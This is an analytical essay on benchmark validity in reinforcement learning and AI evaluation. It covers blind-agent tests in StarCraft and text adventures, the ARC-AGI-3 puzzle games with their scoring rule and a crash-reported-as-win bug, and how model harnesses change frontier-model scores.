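The choice of map affects what a good score means. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) trains agents on recorded battles and reports results for three original maps. Its method comes first on a set of recordings from 2s3z, with a 59% win rate against 57% for an agent that imitates the recordings, but this lead is within the reported spread. Even a large lead would be little evidence of how well the agent uses its observations, since blind agents can master this map.

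*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) puts its SMAC results in the main text and also reports a 0.3% win rate on a SMACv2 map. The paper attributes the difference in results to SMAC's fixed scenarios. But its agents trained for only about 287,000 steps on the SMACv2 map, compared with 10 million in Ellis and colleagues' work, so the short training could explain much of the failure.

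### Zork in code

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open trap". In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether agents use the meaning of these texts. They trained agents on 12 games from Jericho, a benchmark of text adventures written by people.

Their ordinary agent, DRRN, converts the description and each possible command into lists of numbers, then estimates how many points each command will lead to. As is common, the researchers gave it a list of commands that would have an effect in the current situation, so it did not have to generate commands itself.

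For the scrambled version, a program turned every text into a code and used the code to generate a fixed list of random numbers. In Zork I, a description of the living room became 0x6fc and "move rug" became 0x3a04. The same text always produced the same code, but changing one word produced an unrelated code. A third agent could read the commands but saw the name of its location instead of the full description.

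The researchers trained each agent three times on each game for 100,000 steps. They kept the game's random seed fixed, so chance events did not vary between episodes. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Full text | Scrambled codes | Location name only | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| Deephome | 57 | 58 | 8.5 | 300 |
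| Detective | 290 | 290 | 86.3 | 360 |
| Dragon | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.4 | 25 |
| Enchanter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Inhumane | 21.1 | 21.9 | 12.4 | 90 |
| Library | 15.7 | 17 | 12.8 | 30 |
| Ludicorp | 12.7 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 150 |
| Omniquest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 50 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 51.9 | 21.7 | 70 |
| Zork I | 39.4 | 35.5 | 29 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7 |
| Average share of maximum | 21% | 25% | 12% | |

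The agent with scrambled codes did worse than the ordinary agent only in Zork I. Its higher average comes mostly from Pentari, so it is safer to conclude that removing the meaning did no harm than that it helped. Neither agent played well overall, and both earned about a tenth of the available points in Zork I.

Codes are enough because the agent only has to recognise a situation it has met before, without knowing that there is a rug or a trapdoor. Suppose it chooses command 0x3a04 in situation 0x6fc, which leads to situation 0x103b, where a second command earns points. Training raises the value of the second command, and then the value of choosing 0x3a04 in 0x6fc. When the same description appears in a later episode, it produces the same code, so the agent can choose the command that worked.

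Knowing what the words mean would help a person guess what to try first. The agent can manage without this knowledge by repeatedly trying the commands on a short list, in a game that always restarts the same way.

The results of the agent that saw only location names show that the codes do carry useful information. Different situations in the same room look identical to this agent, so it cannot learn a different command for each. In Detective, its best episodes reached 350 points, more than either of the other agents scored, but it could not repeat them reliably and averaged 86.3.

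### What a blind win proves

The StarCraft test removes nearly all information about the current state. A blind agent can follow a sequence of moves, much like the Brute, but it has almost no way to notice that a battle has gone differently. The text-adventure test scrambles the text, which removes only its meaning, so the agent's policy is still closed-loop. If a thief appears unexpectedly in Zork I, the description changes, and the agent receives a different code and can respond with a different command.

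The two weaknesses need different remedies. The blind StarCraft agents failed once armies and positions were randomized. When Yao and colleagues varied the random seed between episodes of the text adventures, the ordinary and scrambled agents still scored about the same, around 17% of the maximum, because most of the texts still recurred. Sticky actions would probably not separate the two agents either, since the scrambled agent would still receive the code for wherever it ended up. Yao and colleagues instead suggest training agents on some games and testing them on others, where the codes would be unfamiliar.

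A blind agent's success proves that the task does not require the information the researchers hid, so a high score is no evidence that an agent uses that information. This holds even if only one algorithm succeeds. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is needed, because training may have missed a sequence of actions that works, as MAPPO's did on 2c_vs_64zg.

As with the Brute and DQN, a blind agent's success does not prove that sighted agents ignore what they see. Yao and colleagues tested this separately. They kept the part of each agent that had learned to represent text in Zork I and retrained the rest on Zork III. The ordinary agent did worse than the one with random codes, so what it had learned about the text of Zork I did not help it in a similar game. A version with extra training to connect descriptions with commands scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with about 0.3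 for the agent with random codes.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, ran a similar check on a team of four agents. Each agent chose an action and predicted what the others would do, and the team earned points for correct predictions. Sighted agents could see their neighbours' previous actions, while blind agents received no information, not even the time step. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with scripted players.

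| Agent | Original team | With two scripted players |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well in the original team because all four had settled into predictable habits. The sighted agents had learned to rely on similar habits, and they did about as badly as the blind ones when their partners changed. Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside scripted players, each starting at a random point in its routine. Sighted agents with memory learned to predict these players, but blind agents could not. The original sighted agents could also have learned from their observations, but their task gave them little reason to.

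## ARC-AGI-3: search and shortcuts in deterministic puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation created to test how well an agent copes with a game it has never seen. The games are deterministic, so a program can map one by trying moves and recording what each does. The designers knew this because search programs won a trial contest in 2025. In response, they kept most of the games secret and scored agents by how few moves they need, but did not add randomness.

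### Puzzles without instructions

According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The game waits for the player between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches a target, and then brings it to the target. Later levels add new rules. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games, or about seven per game.

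### The preview contest

In July and August 2025, the foundation ran a 30-day contest with six early games, three public and three hidden. Teams competed to complete the most levels of the hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The foundation also calculated an early version of its efficiency score, which compares an agent's number of actions with a person's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

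| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states, with a learned ranking of moves | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of game states, no learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
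| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose won without understanding what the games were about. Games played by clicking have 4,096 cells to choose from, and most clicks do nothing. While playing, the agent trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then concentrated on those actions. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where to click.

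The ranking depends on the measure. By efficiency score, Fluxonian would have placed second instead of Blind Squirrel. Tomas Engine completed only one level, in 79 actions, but its efficiency score was slightly higher than that of the third-place agent, which completed 12 levels.

ARC Prize later conceded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search" and that a few could be beaten by brute force, without reasoning.

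### Why a map of the game can be trusted

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-placed agent, which needs no training. As it plays, the agent builds a graph in which each node is a screen it has seen and each arrow is an action that led from one screen to another. If the current screen has an untried action, the agent tries it. Otherwise, it follows the arrows to the nearest screen that has one. In clicking games, it starts with shapes that look like buttons, judging by their size, form and colour.

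The screens include a bar that shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. This bar would make the same position look like a new screen on each visit, so the program covers the bar before comparing screens. Two routes to the same position then lead to one node, whereas the Brute would have stored them separately.

Because the games are deterministic, the agent, like the Brute, needs to try each action only once, and a long route of arrows works as reliably as a short one. A graph search needs at most 230 moves on Salimans and Chen's 20-step cliff path, where a random walker needs about a million tries. The agent falls off at most once at each of the 20 positions, then walks back to try the other action.

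Rudakov and colleagues say their method would fail in games that involve chance or where the screen doesn't show the full state.

In eight-hour runs, the agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games, 14 in the public games and 16 in the hidden ones. With only 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19 levels, while random play solved nine. Fluxonian, with a similar number of actions, solved five levels in the hidden games, while random play solved six.

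The agent's official result was 12 levels in the hidden games instead of 16 because of a bug in its own code. When an action reset the level, the code did not mark that action as tried, so the agent could keep repeating it. The official run is still the stricter test because the contest's organisers ran the agent on games its developers had not seen.

### Testing the games with random play

For the full benchmark, the foundation tested its games with programs before it tested them on people. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes three rounds of random play. In the first, a program plays for up to 50,000 steps and should not beat any level by accident. In the second, it plays for 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level after the first. The third is another million steps across all levels, mainly to find crashes and faulty screens. The foundation also tests for determinism by replaying recorded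 wins and losses to check that they come out the same.

A separate program builds a graph of each level, much as Rudakov and colleagues' agent does, but the program also has access to the game's hidden variables. It uses the graph to estimate how often random play would win. The foundation allows at most one random win in 10,000 attempts.

The first level of ls20 is far over that limit because random play wins it once in 355 attempts. The report accepts some lucky wins on first levels, which serve as tutorials, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule that no level should be won within 50,000 steps. Such wins have little effect on scores because first levels carry little weight. ls20 has seven levels, and completing only the first earns at most 1/28 of the game's score, or 3.6%.

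A bigger limitation is that all of these rounds test only random play. The cliff path would probably pass a test of a million random steps, yet a graph search solves it in 230. StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel did not play at random either. Random-play checks remove puzzles that can be solved by chance, but the scoring rule still has to account for systematic search.

### The scoring rule

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level $l$ that the agent completes, the *ARC-AGI-3* report defines

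$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h_l$ is the human baseline. An uncompleted level scores zero. If the baseline is 30 actions and the agent takes 60, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 25%. An agent that takes 300 actions gets 1%.

The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completed the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

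Level 5 therefore counts five times as much as level 1. The first term stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for missing later levels. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games.

Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game in 8, 20 and 60 actions, against baselines of 10, 20 and 30. The ratios of baseline to actions are 1.25, 1 and 0.5. The first is capped at 1.15, and squaring the ratios gives level scores of 1.3225, 1 and 0.25. Weighting these by 1, 2 and 3 gives 1.3225 + 2 + 0.75 = 4.0725, and dividing by 15, the total weight of all five levels, gives 27.2%. This is below the limit of 6/15, or 40%, for three completed levels, so the limit has no effect.

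The report's equation squares the 1.15, which allows a level score of up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. With a 115% maximum, the example comes to 26.0%. The foundation added the limit partly to contain exploits. Without it, an agent that found a two-action trick on a level with a baseline of 20 would earn 100 times the normal full score for that level. The limit lets the trick count but keeps it from outweighing the rest of the game.

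On its official leaderboard, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. At that point, the agent could earn at most 4% for completing the level.

### Which human?

At launch in March 2026, $h_l$ was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. On 14 April the foundation switched to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, so a baseline set by one of the best runs partly measured luck. The same update raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

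The baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle player when everyone who completed the level is ranked by action count. With an even number of players, it is set by whichever of the middle two took more actions, so the third-place player sets the baseline whether four or five people finished. The technical report calls this player the "upper-median best" human, which makes the baseline sound more demanding than it is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, which is the same except for the rule for even numbers.

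Many people got stuck, and they don't count towards the baseline. Only two of the 12 people who tried sp80 finished it, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one, usually out of about ten who tried. An agent that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical participant, who would have failed to finish some of the games.

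A public-game score also needs a date, because the foundation replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the day it changed the baseline, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

### Winning nine levels with one click

Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that all 25 public games are "reachable" without intelligence. In Liew's tests, ten games needed only a single blind action, and five needed a particular action, taken after the agent had seen its effect. Another eight needed one action repeated 50 to 200 times. The remaining two took repeated presses of one key and some varied exploration. Liew concludes that the public games cannot be used to distinguish intelligent exploration from trivial tricks.

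"Reachable" here means the foundation's software library reported a win. It is hard to see how these could be real wins. Liew lists bp35 as winnable with one click, but it has nine levels, and only two of 14 people finished it. For ls20, the reported winning strategy is to press the same key 129 times, which could not carry a symbol around seven different maps.

The paper contains a likely explanation. ARC Prize's *Execute complex action (requires x,y)* specifies that a click, which the library calls ACTION6, needs two coordinates from 0 to 63. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click with empty coordinates crashes the game, and the library then catches the error and reports a win. Liew says such a win is not legitimate and treats it as a separate finding from the one-action wins.

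The two are probably related. Liew searched for short solutions by trying all 399 sequences of up to three actions. Since 399 is 7 + 49 + 343, the search used seven actions and treated a click as one of them, instead of as 4,096 possible actions. Its clicks must have had either fixed coordinates or none. In ft09, the game Liew's own agent won most reliably, the library logged an ACTION6 error just before the win in all four runs that Liew examined.

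The result from Liew's random agent supports the same conclusion. The agent took 200 actions in each of the 25 games and won none. If it chose evenly among seven actions, it would have clicked about 29 times per game, so it should have won five of the games if one click were enough to win them. The results are consistent if the random agent's clicks had proper coordinates and the other clicks did not.

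The crash does not obviously explain the wins from repeated key presses. But three of those games took 128, 129 and 130 presses, which looks more like reaching a move limit than solving three different puzzles. ARC Prize documents that any action except a reset returns an error once a game is over. If the library also counted that error as a win, pressing any key for long enough would "solve" the game. This is a guess, and checking it would require rerunning the games.

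Liew's scores for AERA, the agent the paper introduces, have a related problem. The paper reports four wins on the 25 public games and an RHAE of 0.2116. The official formula caps each game at 100%, so four wins give at most 0.16. The reported 0.2116 is 4 × 1.3225 / 25, which treats the maximum score for a single level as the score for each game won.

Liew confirmed the empty-click flaw on a local machine running version 0.9.8 of the library, but not on the competition server. The next version came out on 10 June 2026, about three weeks after the paper, and ARC Prize lists only one change for it, which concerns error logs. ARC Prize does not appear to have replied publicly. The checks with random play could easily have missed the flaw, because a program that makes only valid moves never sends an empty click.

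The bug is worth fixing, but the evidence doesn't show that the puzzles are trivial. Liew is right that scores on the public games prove little, but the reason is that a program can win them by replaying recorded moves. The foundation had already reached the same conclusion, and it demonstrated the problem by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 games using moves recorded from people.

### Does a penalty on moves replace randomness?

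That replay program shows that the penalty cannot prevent memorisation. RHAE gives full marks to a good memorised list of moves, which sticky actions would have made fail, because nobody needs fewer actions than a player who already knows the solution. ARC-AGI-3 instead prevents memorisation by keeping its games secret. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks from the 55 games it uses to test models through outside companies' systems.

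The penalty works well against search during the test. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for each level it completed. On a level with a baseline of 50 actions, an agent that needed 14,000 would score about 0.001%, and the official leaderboard would have stopped it after 250. The foundation began squaring the ratio after the preview, so the preview score of 12.58% is a poor guide to how such an agent would score now. It is also a poor comparison for Liew's contest entry, which scored 30% on different games.

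The rule seems to have had its intended effect in the 2026 competition. ARC Prize reported that the top three entries at the end of June were all built around language models. The winner came from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. This agent tests guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time and records what it has confirmed or ruled out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final with 72.56%. Language models also improved a great deal that year, so the scoring rule does not fully explain these results. ARC Prize still finds that brute-force agents need far more actions than people, while the best language models need about as many as people, or fewer, once they have understood a game.

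The penalty counts only moves made in the scored game, so reasoning, running code and simulating moves don't lower the score. That is reasonable when an agent has worked out the rules for itself and plans with them. But Liew's contest entry searches through sequences of actions offline, for up to 180 seconds per level, and then plays the one that wins. If a search like that runs on a separate copy of the game, thousands of failed attempts go uncounted and the final score looks like quick understanding. The dispute over Montezuma's Revenge involved the same issue, since Go-Explore could restore saved states, unlike its rival.

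The penalty also doesn't test whether an agent can recover when a move goes wrong, because in these games a correct plan always works. Sticky actions would be a poor remedy, since one unwanted move can ruin a puzzle and agents would lose points through bad luck, which the foundation had just changed its baseline to avoid. Randomizing the layout for every attempt, as SMACv2 does with its armies, would suit puzzles better, and replayed solutions would fail even if a game leaked. But the designers would have to make sure that people could solve every layout, and testing a single version of each game already took nearly 500 participants.

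## One model, two scores: harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses (the code that connects a model to a game). The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, on the same games and with the same scoring rule. The difference came from the harnesses, mainly from how much of its earlier thinking the model could still read when it chose its next move.

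### What the harness supplies

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, and the model keeps nothing between requests. For each move, the harness sends the model a text, the model writes a reply, and the harness passes the action in that reply to the game. The harness then builds the text for the next move from parts of the earlier exchange. If that text leaves out a plan the model made ten moves ago, the model no longer has the plan. In a long game, the harness has to drop or shorten parts of the exchange because the *context window*, the amount of text a model can read at once, is limited.

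The harness also controls what the model sees and what it can do. It can send an ARC-AGI-3 screen as a grid of symbols, a picture, or both. Some harnesses only let the model press the game's buttons, while others let it write and run programs, such as a maze solver that tries out routes before the model commits to one. RHAE doesn't count these trial routes.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the foundation's official harness was minimal. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and that the harness will carry out the last action in its reply and pass the whole reply on to the next turn. The model gets no tools, but it can leave itself notes in its replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%.

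### A player who forgets the plan after every move

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so the company looked at how the model had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

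OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. The harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and the brief notes in the replies. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products, so the test also ran Sol under conditions it had not been trained for.

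The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character for each of the 4,096 cells on a screen, the conversation can hold about 42 screens, and fewer if the game shows animations. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so an agent that needed the same number could have its opening moves deleted before it finished.

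OpenAI rebuilt the harness with two features of its API. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

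OpenAI reports a score only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its harness also set the limit at 175,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, while the official harness counted characters. OpenAI says this makes little difference because its models process each grid cell as one token. That seems right for a conversation that is mostly grids.

The diagnosis casts doubt on an earlier explanation of low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 recorded runs and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the mirror effect in the game ar25 but kept changing its guess about what kind of game it was, going through Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A player who had to reinterpret the game at every move would behave roughly this way. Opus 4.7 tended instead to stick to a wrong theory,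 which forgetting explains less well. OpenAI reports a retest only for Sol, so the harness remains a plausible but untested explanation for GPT-5.5's 0.43% score.

### Scores from two sets of games

The new settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, from an official 13.33% to 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists that official score separately from Sol's official 7.78% on the 55 *semi-private* games, which the foundation keeps hidden and uses to test commercial models. Comparing the 38.3% with the 7.78% would make the improvement look fivefold, but the two scores come from different games.

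| Model | Harness | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | official | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | official | not reported | 30.2% |

The same mistake affects the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores came from different games and different harnesses. If the new settings had also tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, it would have reached about 22%, well below Opus 5. That is only a rough guess, because the gain might not be the same on other games. The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it replies. Sol's official score was for maximum effort,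 while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to run Opus 5 only at "High".

Scores on the public games can't be converted to semi-private scores by a fixed ratio. Opus 4.8 scored 3.5 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, while for Sol the ratio was 1.7. The foundation has also contradicted itself about which set is harder. Its technical report and its comments on Opus 4.8 say that it made the public games easier on purpose, but its *Official Testing Policy* says that the public games are harder and that the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private ones. The scores in the table support the claim that the public games are easier.

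### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* uses memory features built by the model's developer, which for Astra are the two features OpenAI recommended in July. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort.

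| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

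The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter, and it cost less.

The differences within the adapter column are too small to interpret. The foundation's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so "high" may have scored above "max" by luck.

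In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A possible reason is that with reasoning switched off, the model does any thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If this is right, private reasoning lowered the score only because it was discarded. This also suggests that retained reasoning cannot explain the adapter's whole effect, since the gap is 61.5 points even with reasoning switched off. Compaction may explain much of the rest. Testing this would require runs with each feature on its own, which the foundation has not published.

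With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Human testers had found the games easier to finish than the early models did. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games, but Astra overtook them, at least with its memory intact.

The widely reported comparison again mixed scores from two setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase over Sol in two months. There is no matching comparison for the adapter, because Sol's result with OpenAI's settings comes from the public games.

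### Harnesses made for the benchmark

OpenAI's two settings are general features that any customer can switch on. Other teams have written harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation treats these differently because they can contain a lot of human problem-solving.

Its main evidence comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University built before the launch. The harness lets a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concludes that such harnesses help on games their makers have seen but not on new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise calls tr87 "known" and bp35 "unfamiliar".

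The foundation's own account undermines this reading. The Duke researchers had only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. By that account, tr87 and bp35 were both new to them, so the 97.1% on tr87 is evidence that a harness can carry over to an unseen game, though not to every one. Two games are weak evidence for either conclusion. The team's entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reports 50.2% over the whole public set, which suggests that the harness helps in many games and is useless in others.

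With the harness, Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves well enough to play tr87 nearly perfectly, so an inability to see the screen does not explain its 0% without the harness.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the 25 public games in two harnesses with the same game interface. Both harnesses could run code and save notes. One, Hermes, is a general-purpose agent. The other, the team's own, also has a separate step that rereads the record of play and rewrites the notes, the instructions and a library of reusable routines.

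| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but got less than half the score. Under RHAE, a level scores less than 0.5% if the model takes 15 times as many actions as a human, and about 44% if it takes 1.5 times as many. The model in Hermes repeatedly wrote useful programs without saving them, whereas 62% of the actions in Continual Harness came from saved routines.

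The comparison isn't perfect. Continual Harness stopped a level after five times the human baseline, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions, so Continual Harness could never have averaged as high as 15. This explains some of the difference in the third row but hardly any of the difference in score, because levels completed past that limit earn very little. The team also ran each game only once and had designed one of the two harnesses.

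Harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 soon solved nearly all of the public games. By the end of July, three entries on the community leaderboard reported scores of 99% or more. These scores are self-reported and come from different models, and the harness makers could study the games in advance. Zeng and colleagues reached 95.35% with Sol in a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in play, and use it to plan. They reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. This is a milder form of the best-of-ten reporting that inflated scores on Atari 100k, and it probably added only a few points because the first attempts already scored high.

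NVIDIA reported that its AVO agent took Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% matches the official score on the semi-private games. Outside companies do not normally have those games, so the 100% probably comes from the public ones. If so, the two scores come from different sets of games, which is the same problem as in the comparison of 7.8% with 38.3%.

### One interface for all, or each model as sold?

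The foundation originally held that official scores should involve no special harness. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks and co-founded the organisation, argues that general intelligence means handling a new task without help. At the testing centre, people solve the games without instructions or tools. If a model needs an engineer to decide what it should remember, part of its score reflects the engineer's work. A shared interface also removes one explanation for a score difference between two companies' models, as a shared protocol did for Rainbow and DQN.

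This argument works well against a harness that contains hints about the games, but less well against one that retains the model's reasoning between moves. Human testers remember why they pressed the last key, so a harness that deletes the model's plan after each move gives the model a handicap that the human testers didn't have.

A shared interface is not neutral either, because the Standard harness favours models that put their working in the visible reply over models that reason privately. Where a model puts its working depends partly on how the company trained it. After OpenAI published its results, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the official test had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If so, the models were not playing under the same conditions.

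OpenAI argues for testing a model as deployed because this is what customers use. A score obtained with the memory switched off predicts little about the product. But every company then chooses its own test conditions, and the foundation cannot read the private reasoning that OpenAI's system passes from move to move. A company could also keep adding features behind its interface until they amounted to a harness for puzzle games. The foundation expects good ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside the companies' products, as happened when step-by-step reasoning moved from the prompt into the model.

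In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that all customers can use. He accepts that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, and considers it tolerable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. This rule seems sensible, and it clearly allows retained reasoning and compaction.

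Neither position accounts for a company training its model for this kind of game. A bare interface keeps human strategies out of the harness, but the model may still have practiced on similar puzzles during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that these results don't rule out a broad improvement in reasoning, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

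### Two columns, and one that mixes them

Since September, the foundation has published results for both harnesses and labelled them separately. Its policy describes the two sets of results as answers to different questions. Tools such as code execution are off unless the published settings specify otherwise. The policy also caps the cost of each run on the semi-private games at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, so either the foundation made an exception or the policy document is out of date.

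Results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 show why the second score matters. The table combines them with those on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which covers results up to 20 November.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7%, harness not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

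Which model leads depends on the harness. Anthropic's model is 11 points ahead of OpenAI's when both rely on their visible notes, but OpenAI's is ahead when each uses its own company's memory features. The second lead is weak evidence that OpenAI's model is better, because all three models are within 2.5 points of each other at the top of the scale and the foundation runs each test once. With the adapters, all three can solve these games almost completely. Only the Standard harness still separates them, and the gaps may reflect skill at keeping notes as much as skill at working out puzzles.

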